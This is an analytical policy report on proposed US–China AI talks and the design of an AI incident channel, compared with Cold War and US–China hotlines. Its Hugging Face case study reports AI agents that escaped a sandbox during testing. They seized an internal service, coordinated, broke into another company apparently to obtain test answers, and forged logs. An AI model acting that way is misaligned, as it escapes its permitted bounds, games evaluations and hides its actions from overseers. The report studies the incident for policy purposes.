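The sources were most accurate about the date and the American lead, and less accurate about the format. Reuters described the coming talks as the first under Trump's second term "devoted exclusively to AI", but Global Times reported that China's Commerce Ministry placed them within the trade consultations. The sources may have accurately described the plan as it stood in early September and not heard about a later change.

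The sources were also less certain about the Chinese side. Chen's report in May named Liao, the July source said Beijing had not decided, and the September source gave two names. The sources may have known Washington better than Beijing, or Beijing may have decided late. Either way, claims about China's aims deserve more caution than claims about US aims.

The most important item missing from the agenda that Reuters' source described was an incident channel. Officials discussed creating one two weeks later, on 20 September, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Unnamed officials had already told the Los Angeles Times in May about quiet discussions of an emergency channel. But anyone relying on the September Reuters story would have expected an arrangement between companies, while Bessent proposed one between governments.

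The number of sources is only a rough guide to reliability. Five people who heard about the same internal meeting provide less evidence than five who learned of the plan separately, and readers can't tell which kind of sources a story has. In the July and September stories, though, the claims with several sources were mostly about dates and names, and most of those proved correct. The claims about each government's aims usually came from one person, and outsiders could not verify most of them even after the talks.

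### The White House denial

The early September story included a denial from an unnamed White House official, who told Reuters, "There is currently no planned AI-related meeting in mid-September." About two weeks later, Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in Manhattan.

The statement may have been true when the official made it. The two governments might not yet have fixed a date, and 20 September is late for "mid-September". The denial is harder to defend on the grounds that the New York meeting was really about trade, because the official ruled out any "AI-related" meeting, and a trade meeting with AI on its agenda would seem to qualify.

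The White House declined to comment on the AI talks in general, so the denial covered only a particular meeting at a particular time and left open whether talks were coming. It would have been wrong to read it as a rejection of the whole report. Official silence about the October report is also weak evidence against it, because most of the agencies that Reuters contacted in July and September said nothing about talks that then took place.

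### The October report and the official record

Neither government appears to have contradicted the October report before the Shenzhen summit. Official statements supported some parts of it much better than others.

Regular dialogue is the best-supported part of the unnamed sources' account, since both September texts mention the dialogue. Beijing also called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). But official statements confirmed only one further meeting, not a regular series.

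The agreed channel shows that the two governments intended to communicate about incidents, but responding to one also requires someone to receive the warning, check it and decide what to do. Public statements still left those steps open two days before the summit, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Specialists may have been working on them in private. "Incident response" may also have been just a broader name for the channel both governments had already announced.

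The official record only partly supports the account of information exchange given by Reuters' source, who said laboratories would share information to prevent cyberattacks. Bessent expected a comparison of testing methods, which officials could carry out at a scheduled meeting. Information about attacks would have to be shared quickly to be useful, and sharing it could reveal weaknesses in a company's own systems. No official had publicly committed to sharing that information.

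Official statements left open whether the technical talks were taking place. The closest to confirmation was a promise by China's Commerce Ministry on 24 September to stay in close contact with Washington on follow-up work under the trade mechanism. That could have included specialists working on an AI channel, but it could equally have meant tariffs. The report that they were taking place is still plausible, because the September clauses omitted nearly every practical detail, and someone below ministerial level would normally have to supply those details before leaders could announce a working system. The report also fits the July source's claim that Beijing wanted technical discussions, although one anonymous claim is weak evidence for another.

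If specialists did meet in October, they were probably preparing for the official exchange due in November, not holding it early.

The public record is consistent with the claim that the two sides contested the agenda, though it does not show what either delegation asked for in private. On the day The Star reprinted the story, Wang Yi called for global rules that went well beyond Bessent's proposals. In July, analysts had told Reuters that Beijing would want to discuss Mythos, how Washington would control the release of future frontier models, and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. None of those subjects appears in the September clause.

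The public evidence suggests that Washington was still keeping export controls separate from AI safety, as it had in September, although they are an obvious candidate for a disputed item. In November, a controversy involving Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, raised doubts about whether the controls still worked. American officials nevertheless did not expect Trump to bring it up with Xi, according to *黄仁勋事件为“习特会”添科技阴影* (2026), a report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

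The White House had confirmed by 14 November that Trump would meet Xi during the APEC summit in Shenzhen, but neither Bessent nor the SCMP's sources had promised a specific announcement there. A forecast of a "potential deliverable" would fit almost any outcome. An official who wanted an agreement could also have told the newspaper that one was close in order to make it more awkward to abandon. Nothing in the public record shows that this happened, but the possibility is a reason to treat the report as better evidence that officials were working on an announcement than that the leaders would make one.

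## What an AI incident channel would have to specify

In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel but published no rules for using it. Before it could carry a warning, officials would have to decide who looks for incidents, which ones are serious enough to report, who sends the message and what the other side does with it. Researchers in both countries have published proposals on most of these points but disagree on several.

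The planned channel and dialogue include no enforcement or verification, as Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* Neither government could punish the other for staying silent or check that a warning was complete. In a voluntary channel, a government sends only the warnings it thinks are worth sending, so the rules have to make reporting an accident less risky than hiding it.

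### Detection

A government can warn others only about incidents it knows of, and the first people to notice one usually work for the company that built the model or the organisation it harmed. Yet Lim and Kok noted in September that the American proposal lacked any private-sector involvement. Domestic reporting rules therefore mostly determine what Washington and Beijing learn, and how soon.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the main reporting duties come from the states. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law shortens this to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. State officials may pass reports on to the federal government but don't have to, and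 they must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the text of the law on CounselStack.

The definition of an incident is a bigger obstacle than the deadline. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois all use the same definition. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company can often establish these things only by investigating, so it may not know whether it has to report until it has largely worked out what happened.

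China's deadlines are much shorter. Under its cybersecurity incident rules, which took effect in November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious incident, and most other network operators have four. These rules cover damage to networks, so a Chinese company attacked by an AI agent would have to report quickly, but it is less clear whether a Chinese developer would have to report that its agent had attacked someone else's systems. China's 2025 national emergency response plan does list AI incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to Elmgren and Koh in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank.

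Under formal reporting rules, Beijing would hear about a serious attack on a Chinese network within hours, while Washington might wait two weeks to hear that an American model had caused one. Washington could also find out informally, since CAISI has testing agreements with the main American developers and a worried company could call. Elmgren and Koh consider incident reporting underdeveloped in both countries but would start on the channel anyway, because waiting for mature domestic systems could take too long.

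Both governments could also look for trouble before anyone reports it. Intelligence agencies try to spot a coming crisis with a method called "indications and warning", in which analysts list warning signs in advance and watch for them. In *Ahead of Beijing*, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, adapts this method to detect early signs that people are losing control of an AI system. Many of those signs would appear first in a developer's internal logs, so the method would still depend on companies' cooperation.

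### Classification

Once officials know about an event, they have to decide whether to report it through the channel. In an article that EconoTimes summarised just before the Shenzhen summit, the writer Christopher LaRoche argued that the two countries lack shared criteria for making that decision. Before the May summit, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had proposed in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026) that they start by working out internationally acceptable ways to classify and rank AI risks, and leave sensitive military matters for later. In September he said that incident classification, designated contacts and emergency procedures would help each side establish the other's intentions early in a crisis.

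Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually gets worse. They would reserve the channel for shared risks, such as accidents, criminal misuse and the theft of a model by a third party, and handle clearly hostile acts by either government elsewhere.

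Xiao Qian, Sun's colleague at Tsinghua, proposes a broader scope in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026): major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models, significant cyber events involving AI, large failures in critical infrastructure, and software vulnerabilities that affect AI. Unexpected behaviour alone could produce many messages, since researchers often see models do surprising things.

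A third approach is to set numerical thresholds, which leave less room for argument. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a one-page proposal, sets them at death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or an hour's serious disruption to critical infrastructure. But $200,000 is very low for a channel between two governments, since an ordinary AI-assisted bank fraud could exceed it. California's figure of $1 billion is too high, because Beijing would probably have learned of a disaster on that scale from the news.

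*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed work on thresholds. It proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, and applies them in sequence. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, how severe the harm was, whether it is spreading across borders and whether anyone can reverse it. Each incident falls into one of three groups: "escalate" if it needs international coordination, "alert" if it is worth sharing, and "discard".

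They then tried the criteria on ten documented incidents. They classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The method worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, but less well for harms that build up from many small cases, such as the psychological effects of chatbots on vulnerable users. That weakness matters less for an emergency line than for a public reporting system, because the two governments could discuss slow harms at ordinary meetings of the AI dialogue.

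Gomez and colleagues' more useful idea for a hotline is a short list of events that officials would escalate before any harm occurs. The list covers AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer's loss of control over a model. It is based on a World Health Organization rule that requires countries to report any case of smallpox or SARS, however few people are ill. Yang (2026) draws a similar comparison in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*. Gomez and colleagues argue that early warning is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the damage. All three conditions could easily apply when a model built in one country causes damage in another.

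The proposals differ most on attacks by governments. One of the ten test cases was a state-sponsored spying campaign that used AI, and the eight criteria put it in the top category. Elmgren and Koh would exclude the same event from the channel. Their choice is better suited to a line between rivals, because few governments will report their own espionage, and a channel full of accusations would soon be useless for discussing accidents. But officials often can't tell an attack from an accident in the first few hours, when they most need to talk. A workable rule would let either side ask about an event before anyone knows whether it was an attack or an accident.

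Xi's September remark about misuse left it unclear whether Beijing wants to cover accidents at all, but Lonergan notes that the Chinese readout of the same meeting also said that "AI must be kept under human control". That makes it easier to argue that the channel should cover runaway models, though the readout doesn't say so.

### The decision to notify

The channel would have to specify who approves a warning. Waiting for approval from Trump or Xi could take most of a day, while a duty officer could send the warning faster but may get it wrong. A sensible compromise would let officials send a short factual notice on their own authority but require their superiors to approve anything that assigns blame. None of the published proposals goes into this much detail.

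The channel would need different deadlines for warnings meant to help governments learn from an accident and warnings meant to prevent a military response. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* allows 48 hours, which is soon enough for the first purpose but far too late for the second. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese experts warn that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave a government minutes to decide whether it was under attack.

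"Information exchange" can also mean two different activities, which are useful to separate. Slides from a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, titled *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe information sharing as continuous and aimed at collective learning, and incident reporting as formal notice to a government body. Elmgren and Koh build on the same distinctions but prefer "notification" to "reporting", because "reporting" suggests a legal duty and their channel would be voluntary.

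### The message

Each side would need staff on duty at all hours, with interpreters and a technical specialist on call to help them understand a warning. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so a message sent in the middle of one capital's working day arrives in the middle of the other's night.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with CAISI's support, and that the foreign ministry run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. They want civilian hosts because military contacts are usually among the first the two countries break off in a dispute. The Cyberspace Administration could instead lead the Chinese end, which would give American officials more direct contact with people who understand the models. Neither version has an obvious place for the US Treasury or He Lifeng's trade team, who negotiated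 the channel. Handing the channel to other agencies would make technical sense, but those agencies would need the authority to interrupt the people in charge.

Xiao recommends starting smaller, by designating emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and adding more formal arrangements later. This would be cheap and quick to set up, but it might also be fragile, because a list of names goes out of date whenever someone changes jobs.

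The recipient also has to know that the message is real. Criminals can already imitate an official's voice with AI, and a forged warning could cause the kind of crisis the channel is meant to prevent. The usual safeguards are an encrypted line, codes agreed in advance and a rule that the recipient calls back on a known number. Officials would need a backup channel too, because the incident could take down the network that carries the warning.

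*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* calls for a short summary covering the model, the nature of the failure, whether it has been contained, its effects and the planned follow-up. Elmgren and Koh would limit messages to technical facts and exclude intelligence and arguments about blame. They suggest building a shared template from existing ones, including a reporting framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

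Each side would insist on withholding some information, such as descriptions of unpatched software flaws, which could help attackers, and details of unreleased models, which could help competitors. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, thinks cooperation might begin with limited, nonsensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. The recipient mainly needs to know what the system is doing, whether it is still running, how to block it and whether its behavior was intended. The sender can usually provide all of that without explaining how the model works.

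### Acknowledgement, clarification and follow-up

Even a voluntary channel needs a rule about answering. If a warning gets no reply, the sender can't tell whether the other side has read it, doubts it or is preparing to retaliate. Chinese officials have left calls on earlier crisis lines unanswered, so American negotiators would have good reason to ask for an acknowledgement within minutes, even if it only confirms that the message has arrived.

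The recipient will then have questions, and the first answers will often be wrong. Arnold and Llerena recommend that American laws require a simple notice at first and a fuller account once the emergency is over. The same approach would suit two governments, as long as neither treats a later correction as proof that the other lied.

There is more disagreement over whether a warning should oblige anyone to act. Under Elmgren and Koh's plan, a warning would create no enforceable duty. A Brookings commentary in July proposed an equally light arrangement, in which experts would meet regularly and perhaps commit to contacting each other between meetings if something urgent happened. It rejected the analyst Paul Triolo's more ambitious idea of a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as cyber operations and the theft of models.

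Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, had gone further still by proposing an agreement modelled on a 1971 US–Soviet one about nuclear accidents. The new agreement could also require advance notice of major AI training runs and new military systems. In one of Ruhl's scenarios, China learns that a civilian AI system in a third country is trying to reach critical infrastructure, and the two governments have minutes to stop it together. A message between them would not be enough, because one of them would have to persuade the third country, or a company, to shut the system down.

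It would be a mistake to oblige the recipient of a warning to hold back from retaliation, because an attacker could then launch an operation, report it as an accident and gain time. The recipient can reasonably promise to reply and to consider the explanation, but not to believe it.

After an emergency, the two sides could examine what went wrong. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS proposal, by Godek and Elmgren, assigns this job to a standing body that would also agree on definitions, share routine information and set notification procedures. Godek and Elmgren would include industry representatives, which would partly fill the gap that Lim and Kok identified. Such reviews work best when nobody expects punishment. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules require investigators to study near misses without assigning blame.

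### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test

The best-documented case for testing these rules is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet, but agents running on them got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found and exchanged information on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

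The damage was limited. The agents gained high-level access to part of Hugging Face's internal systems and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

The table below draws mainly on OpenAI's report.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
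|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in earlier training runs reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw some of this |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents misusing an internal service | OpenAI responders, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | A second alert showed that agents had taken control of that service | OpenAI, which shut it down and resumed testing two days later |
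| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an attack that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by an autonomous AI agent | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| 19 July | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the activity to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible | Everyone |

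For about a week after the attack began, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in but not whose it was, and OpenAI had not noticed that its own agents were responsible. No hotline could have carried a correct explanation before 20 July. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement by 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but public accounts don't show when federal officials learned of OpenAI's role. Even if OpenAI had told them at once, Beijing would have found out only about a day before everyone else.

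An earlier warning was possible. OpenAI concedes in its report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. On 5 July, six days before the break-in, the company knew that agents had seized control of an internal service. Gomez and colleagues would treat a near miss as grounds for an alert if it revealed a weakness that could affect others. But at the time the seizure looked like a contained fault inside one company, and the White House would have been very unlikely to call Beijing about it.

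Whether the attack itself was serious enough to report depends on the test:

| Test | Would the attack qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent's "national security event" | Unclear | Little direct damage, but it showed a dangerous ability |
| California's SB 53 | No, according to a state official | It "did not meet the threshold" |
| Elmgren and Koh | Probably not | It required no large-scale emergency response |
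| *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* | Yes, if losses passed $200,000 | Investigation and repairs could easily cost that much |
| Gomez and colleagues | Probably | Losing control of a model is enough without proof of harm |
| Xiao | Yes | Unexpected model behaviour and a significant cyber event |

Judged only by its effects, the attack was barely a national security event, since Hugging Face is a private company and nobody was hurt. The stronger argument for reporting it is that an unreleased model had escaped from a test and attacked a real company without instructions, and the next target might be a hospital or a foreign ministry. Bessent's phrase can be read as referring to an incident's effects or to what it reveals. California's rules caused a similar problem, and OpenAI later asked for a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California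 to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

If Washington had decided to send a warning on 20 July, a short one could have been useful. Washington would have said that AI agents had left an American company's test environment and attacked another American company, that no government had ordered the attack, and that the developer had begun to contain the agents. It might also have listed signs that Chinese network operators could check for. It would probably have withheld details of the software flaws, some of them still unpatched, and nearly everything about the unreleased model, which is what Beijing would have most wanted to know about.

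This was a relatively easy case, because the developer and victim were in the same country and could talk to each other. If the victim had been a Chinese company, China's rules would have required it to report the attack to Beijing within hours of detection, but the report would have described an unidentified attacker using American-style tools. The developer in San Francisco could have explained the attack, but nobody there had yet noticed the problem. An incident channel would be most valuable in that situation, because Beijing could use it to ask Washington to check with American companies. The American proposal, as Bessent described it, is about sending alerts, but a right to ask questions could matter more for this kind of accident.

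Accidents of this kind have already crossed borders. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June during an internal exercise. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack, but China would have had more reason to suspect one if the model had entered a Chinese government system.

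### Why a government might stay silent

The rules matter only if governments want to use them. Reporting an accident embarrasses a government, may reveal what its models can do, and gives its rival material to use against it. Silence is risky because the other side may discover the incident and mistake it for an attack. In the simplest terms, a government should warn its rival when the expected harm from being misread exceeds the harm from disclosure.

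An example with invented numbers shows how easily the answer can change. Suppose an AI agent from country A accidentally damages a network in country B, and A would lose $10 billion if B mistook the accident for an attack. If A stays silent, there is a 50% chance that B traces the agent to A, and then a 10% chance that B makes that mistake. The expected cost of silence is 50% × 10% × $10 billion, or $500 million. A warning tells B that the agent came from A, but it cuts the chance of a mistake to 1%, for an expected loss of $100 million. Disclosure costs another $300 million, which brings the total to $400 million, so A should send the warning.

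| Hypothetical case | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of a warning | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B has a 50% chance of tracing the agent | $500 million | $400 million | Warn |
| B has only a 10% chance of tracing it | $100 million | $400 million | Stay silent |
| 50% chance, but B doubts A's word, so a 4% risk of misreading remains | $500 million | $700 million | Stay silent |
| As above, but B keeps the report secret, which cuts the disclosure cost to $50 million | $500 million | $450 million | Warn |

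The second case is the most worrying for anyone designing a channel, because a government that expects an accident to go untraced has little reason to admit responsibility. AI agents can make their actions hard to trace, as they did by forging logs in the Hugging Face attack. Better detection in each country would therefore encourage the other to be honest.

In the third case the problem is trust, which no rule can create by itself. Regular contact might help, because officials who have exchanged dozens of routine, accurate messages are more likely to believe an alarming one. Elmgren and Koh want frequent non-emergency exchanges to keep the line working, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of IST argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to make a habit of talking.

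Secrecy is the easiest term of an incident channel to arrange. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* recommends that reports be confidential and carry no penalty, and California already exempts incident reports from its public-records law. But a promise not to punish would be hard for Washington to keep. It has accused Chinese companies of copying American models, and Xiao notes that Bessent has floated sanctions against them. If a Chinese company's accident revealed that it had trained its model on stolen outputs, Beijing would have to assume that an honest report could be used as evidence in a sanctions case.

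The calculation leaves out how a warning benefits everyone else, such as a hospital that blocks an attack because officials passed on the signs in time. Those benefits may be large, but most go to the country that receives the warning, so they give each government a stronger reason to want the other to use the channel than to use it itself.

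## How earlier hotlines and notification agreements have worked

Since 1963 the United States has set up emergency lines and notification rules with Moscow and later with Beijing. Their record is the best evidence on whether governments would use an AI channel. Washington and Moscow have kept their lines working through the war in Ukraine. Beijing has agreed to several lines with Washington but failed to answer in most of the crises that tested them.

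### The Moscow hotline

In 1958, the economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested a direct line between the American and Soviet leaders, according to Simon and Simon (2017) in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*. Washington formally proposed one in April 1962, but the talks stalled until the Cuban Missile Crisis that October showed how badly the leaders needed fast communication. The two governments signed the agreement on 20 June 1963. President Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step".

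The line was a teletype, which prints typed messages, not the red telephone many people imagine. Officials worried that phone calls would lead to hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslations. The United States thought the two sides should generally keep the link for emergencies that moved too fast for normal diplomacy, according to a statement quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

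The Moscow–Washington hotline carried its first substantive message on 5 June 1967, nearly four years after it opened, according to the U.S. State Department's *217. Editorial Note*. Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin wrote to President Lyndon Johnson after Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours, some of them Soviet allies. The two sides exchanged 20 messages in six days.

The most useful exchange came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. Johnson wrote to Kosygin, who had not yet heard about it. Moscow passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson it had done so.

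Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten action, "including military", if Israel did not stop fighting. Six messages followed in little more than three hours. The Americans made no counter-threat and told Moscow that Israel had accepted a ceasefire. Simon and Simon credit the outcome mostly to level-headed American officials, and consider the hotline a poor tool for negotiating in a crisis.

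One reason is that the line was faster than the governments using it. On 6 June a Soviet message went out about ten hours after the leadership had decided on it. On 10 June a KGB officer arranged to sound out an American official over lunch about how Washington would react to Soviet intervention, but by then the leaders had exchanged their messages. An AI alert could cause the same problem if it reached leaders before their own experts had anything to tell them.

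Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in which either side used the hotline during the Cold War. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports dozens of uses, perhaps because it counts messages rather than crises.

### Duties to notify, and people to do it

The 1963 agreement left the leaders to decide when to write. In 1971 Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon would also try to make it harmless. According to FAS, they would use the hotline for urgent messages "in situations requiring prompt clarification".

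The 1971 agreement is good evidence that rivals can accept a duty to report their own accidents. Because no accidental detonation has tested the agreement, it is only weak evidence that they would honour that duty.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in September 1987, have a much fuller record. US Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had wanted offices that could help manage a nuclear terrorism crisis and discuss military doctrine. Soviet negotiators insisted on something narrower, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. The centers became message offices, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry, and mostly sent the notices that arms control treaties required.

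The centres were easier to run because their job was narrow. Negotiators had already agreed what each type of notice would contain, so staff did not need a minister's permission to send one. According to the U.S. State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*, the American centre worked in three eight-hour shifts, always had a Russian-speaking officer on duty, and had written procedures for each kind of message. Staff at the two ends also test the line every two hours.

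The centres exchanged 1,800 messages in 1988 for two agreements. By 1997 the American centre was handling 15,000 notifications a year for 20 agreements, many of them with other countries, FAS reports.

The rules also allowed voluntary "good will" notices, according to a White House statement published by the American Presidency Project. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage sent a message of this kind through the centre on 11 September 2001, saying that the rise in the US military alert level was "not directed at Russia". Moscow could have taken the higher alert for preparation to attack, and the usual military link had gone down when a hijacked plane hit the Pentagon, according to Time. President Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to call President George W. Bush that day, to offer help.

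Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with a near-disaster in 1995. Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry in good time that they would launch a research rocket, but the ministry didn't pass the warning on to the defence ministry. Russian radar operators saw what could have been a missile, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases that control Russia's nuclear weapons. Gottemoeller and Zhukov assume the Russian centre would have delivered the warning, which is plausible but can't be tested.

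### Missile launches

The 1988 launch agreement was among the first to use the centres. Each side gives at least 24 hours' notice before firing a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine. This promise is unusually easy to keep because the launching country has planned the test weeks ahead and the other side's satellites would see the missile anyway. Staying silent would hide very little and could cause a panic.

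The 1988 agreement on notifying missile launches has survived the collapse of most other US–Russian arms control. In 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Washington sent 1,182 notices under New START, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and received 891, both close to the figures for earlier years. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023 but promised to keep giving notice of launches. New START was due to expire on 5 February 2026 (Dawn, *Last US-Russia nuclear pact set to end*, 2026). A month later, a reporter asked Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov whether Washington had given notice of a Minuteman III missile test, and he replied that the 1988 agreement "is working" (B92, *Moscow admits*, 2026).

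The centres have handled far fewer messages about computer incidents, which are closer to AI accidents, than about arms control. The United States and Russia began exchanging cyber notifications in 2013. Gottemoeller and Zhukov publish the American centre's message counts for 2017 to 2022, which total about 12,900 under New START and 26 on cybersecurity. The cyber figure includes notices under a wider European arrangement as well as those with Russia.

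Some of that gap exists because New START listed the events that required a notice, so an officer could look up whether one was due. With a computer intrusion, someone has to judge whether it is serious and who caused it before deciding to write to a rival. There may also have been few intrusions worth reporting in those years. Still, a staffed and trusted line did not by itself produce many reports about computer incidents.

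### The convention written after Chernobyl

After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public until Swedish monitoring stations detected the fallout two days later. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

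The convention answers many of the questions that the September AI clauses leave open. Its text, in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), sets out these duties:

- **Trigger:** a country must report an accident that has released radioactive material, or is likely to, if the material may cross a border and affect another country's safety. This includes accidents at private companies.
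- **First notice:** it must say "forthwith" what happened, when and where.
- **Further details:** it must promptly send what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather, monitoring results, protective measures and how the release will probably develop.
- **Follow-up:** it must update these details and, as far as is practicable, answer questions from affected countries promptly.
- **Contacts:** it must name an office that others can reach at any time.

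Countries may also choose to report smaller accidents. They can take disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless they opted out when they joined.

The Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011 was a relatively easy test of the notification system because a magnitude 9.0 earthquake is impossible to conceal. The International Atomic Energy Agency's on-call emergency manager received word of the earthquake and of possible damage at four nuclear plants (IAEA 2011). This shows only that the agency had someone on duty to receive the report.

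A harder test came in autumn 2017, when stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive material that nuclear reactors produce. French experts used weather data and 368 measurements from 28 countries to trace the release to somewhere between the Volga and the Urals in Russia, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Russia denied that any accident there could have caused it. An international commission investigated but could not agree on the source, as the European nuclear regulators' group ENSREG noted with regret.

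Because the ruthenium did not threaten the health of people in the rest of Europe, a government that had caused the leak could have argued that it fell below the convention's threshold. A precise trigger makes it easier to know when a report is due, but it also gives a reluctant government grounds not to report anything below it.

### Washington's calls to Beijing

The United States and China announced a secure line between their presidents in April 1998, two years after a military confrontation over Taiwan. It worked well at first. In late May, after India tested nuclear weapons, President Bill Clinton called Jiang Zemin, and they talked for 40 minutes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton to China*.

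A year later American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, killing three people. Jiang refused Clinton's call for several days and suspended military contacts. The two men spoke on 14 May 1999, a week after the bombing, and Clinton expressed regret and promised an investigation, according to a Chinese Foreign Ministry account, *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000). Lim and Kok cite the Belgrade case as a reason to doubt that the AI alert system would do better.

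On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The fighter pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing in China. The Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador, according to Freeman and McFarland. President Bush tried about 12 times to reach Chinese president Jiang Zemin over "several agonizing days", as he wrote in a memoir quoted by The Wire China. The two governments settled the matter through ordinary diplomacy, and the crew went home after 11 days.

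American defence officials then spent years asking for a military line. China agreed to a defence telephone link in February 2008, and the two sides added video in 2015. The link clearly succeeded in the autumn of 2020, when General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, used it to reassure his Chinese counterpart. Chinese officials had feared that President Trump might start a crisis with China before the American election.

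The September 2015 cyber agreement is the closest US–China precedent for an AI channel. President Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. They also promised to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity and to set up a hotline for requests that ran into difficulty. The hotline was in place in 2016, but no well-known emergency has tested it. The cyber talks that supported it lapsed after 2017, and by the end of 2018 American prosecutors were again charging Chinese hackers with stealing business secrets for the Chinese government.

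In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Beijing then cancelled talks between senior commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on climate change and illegal drugs.

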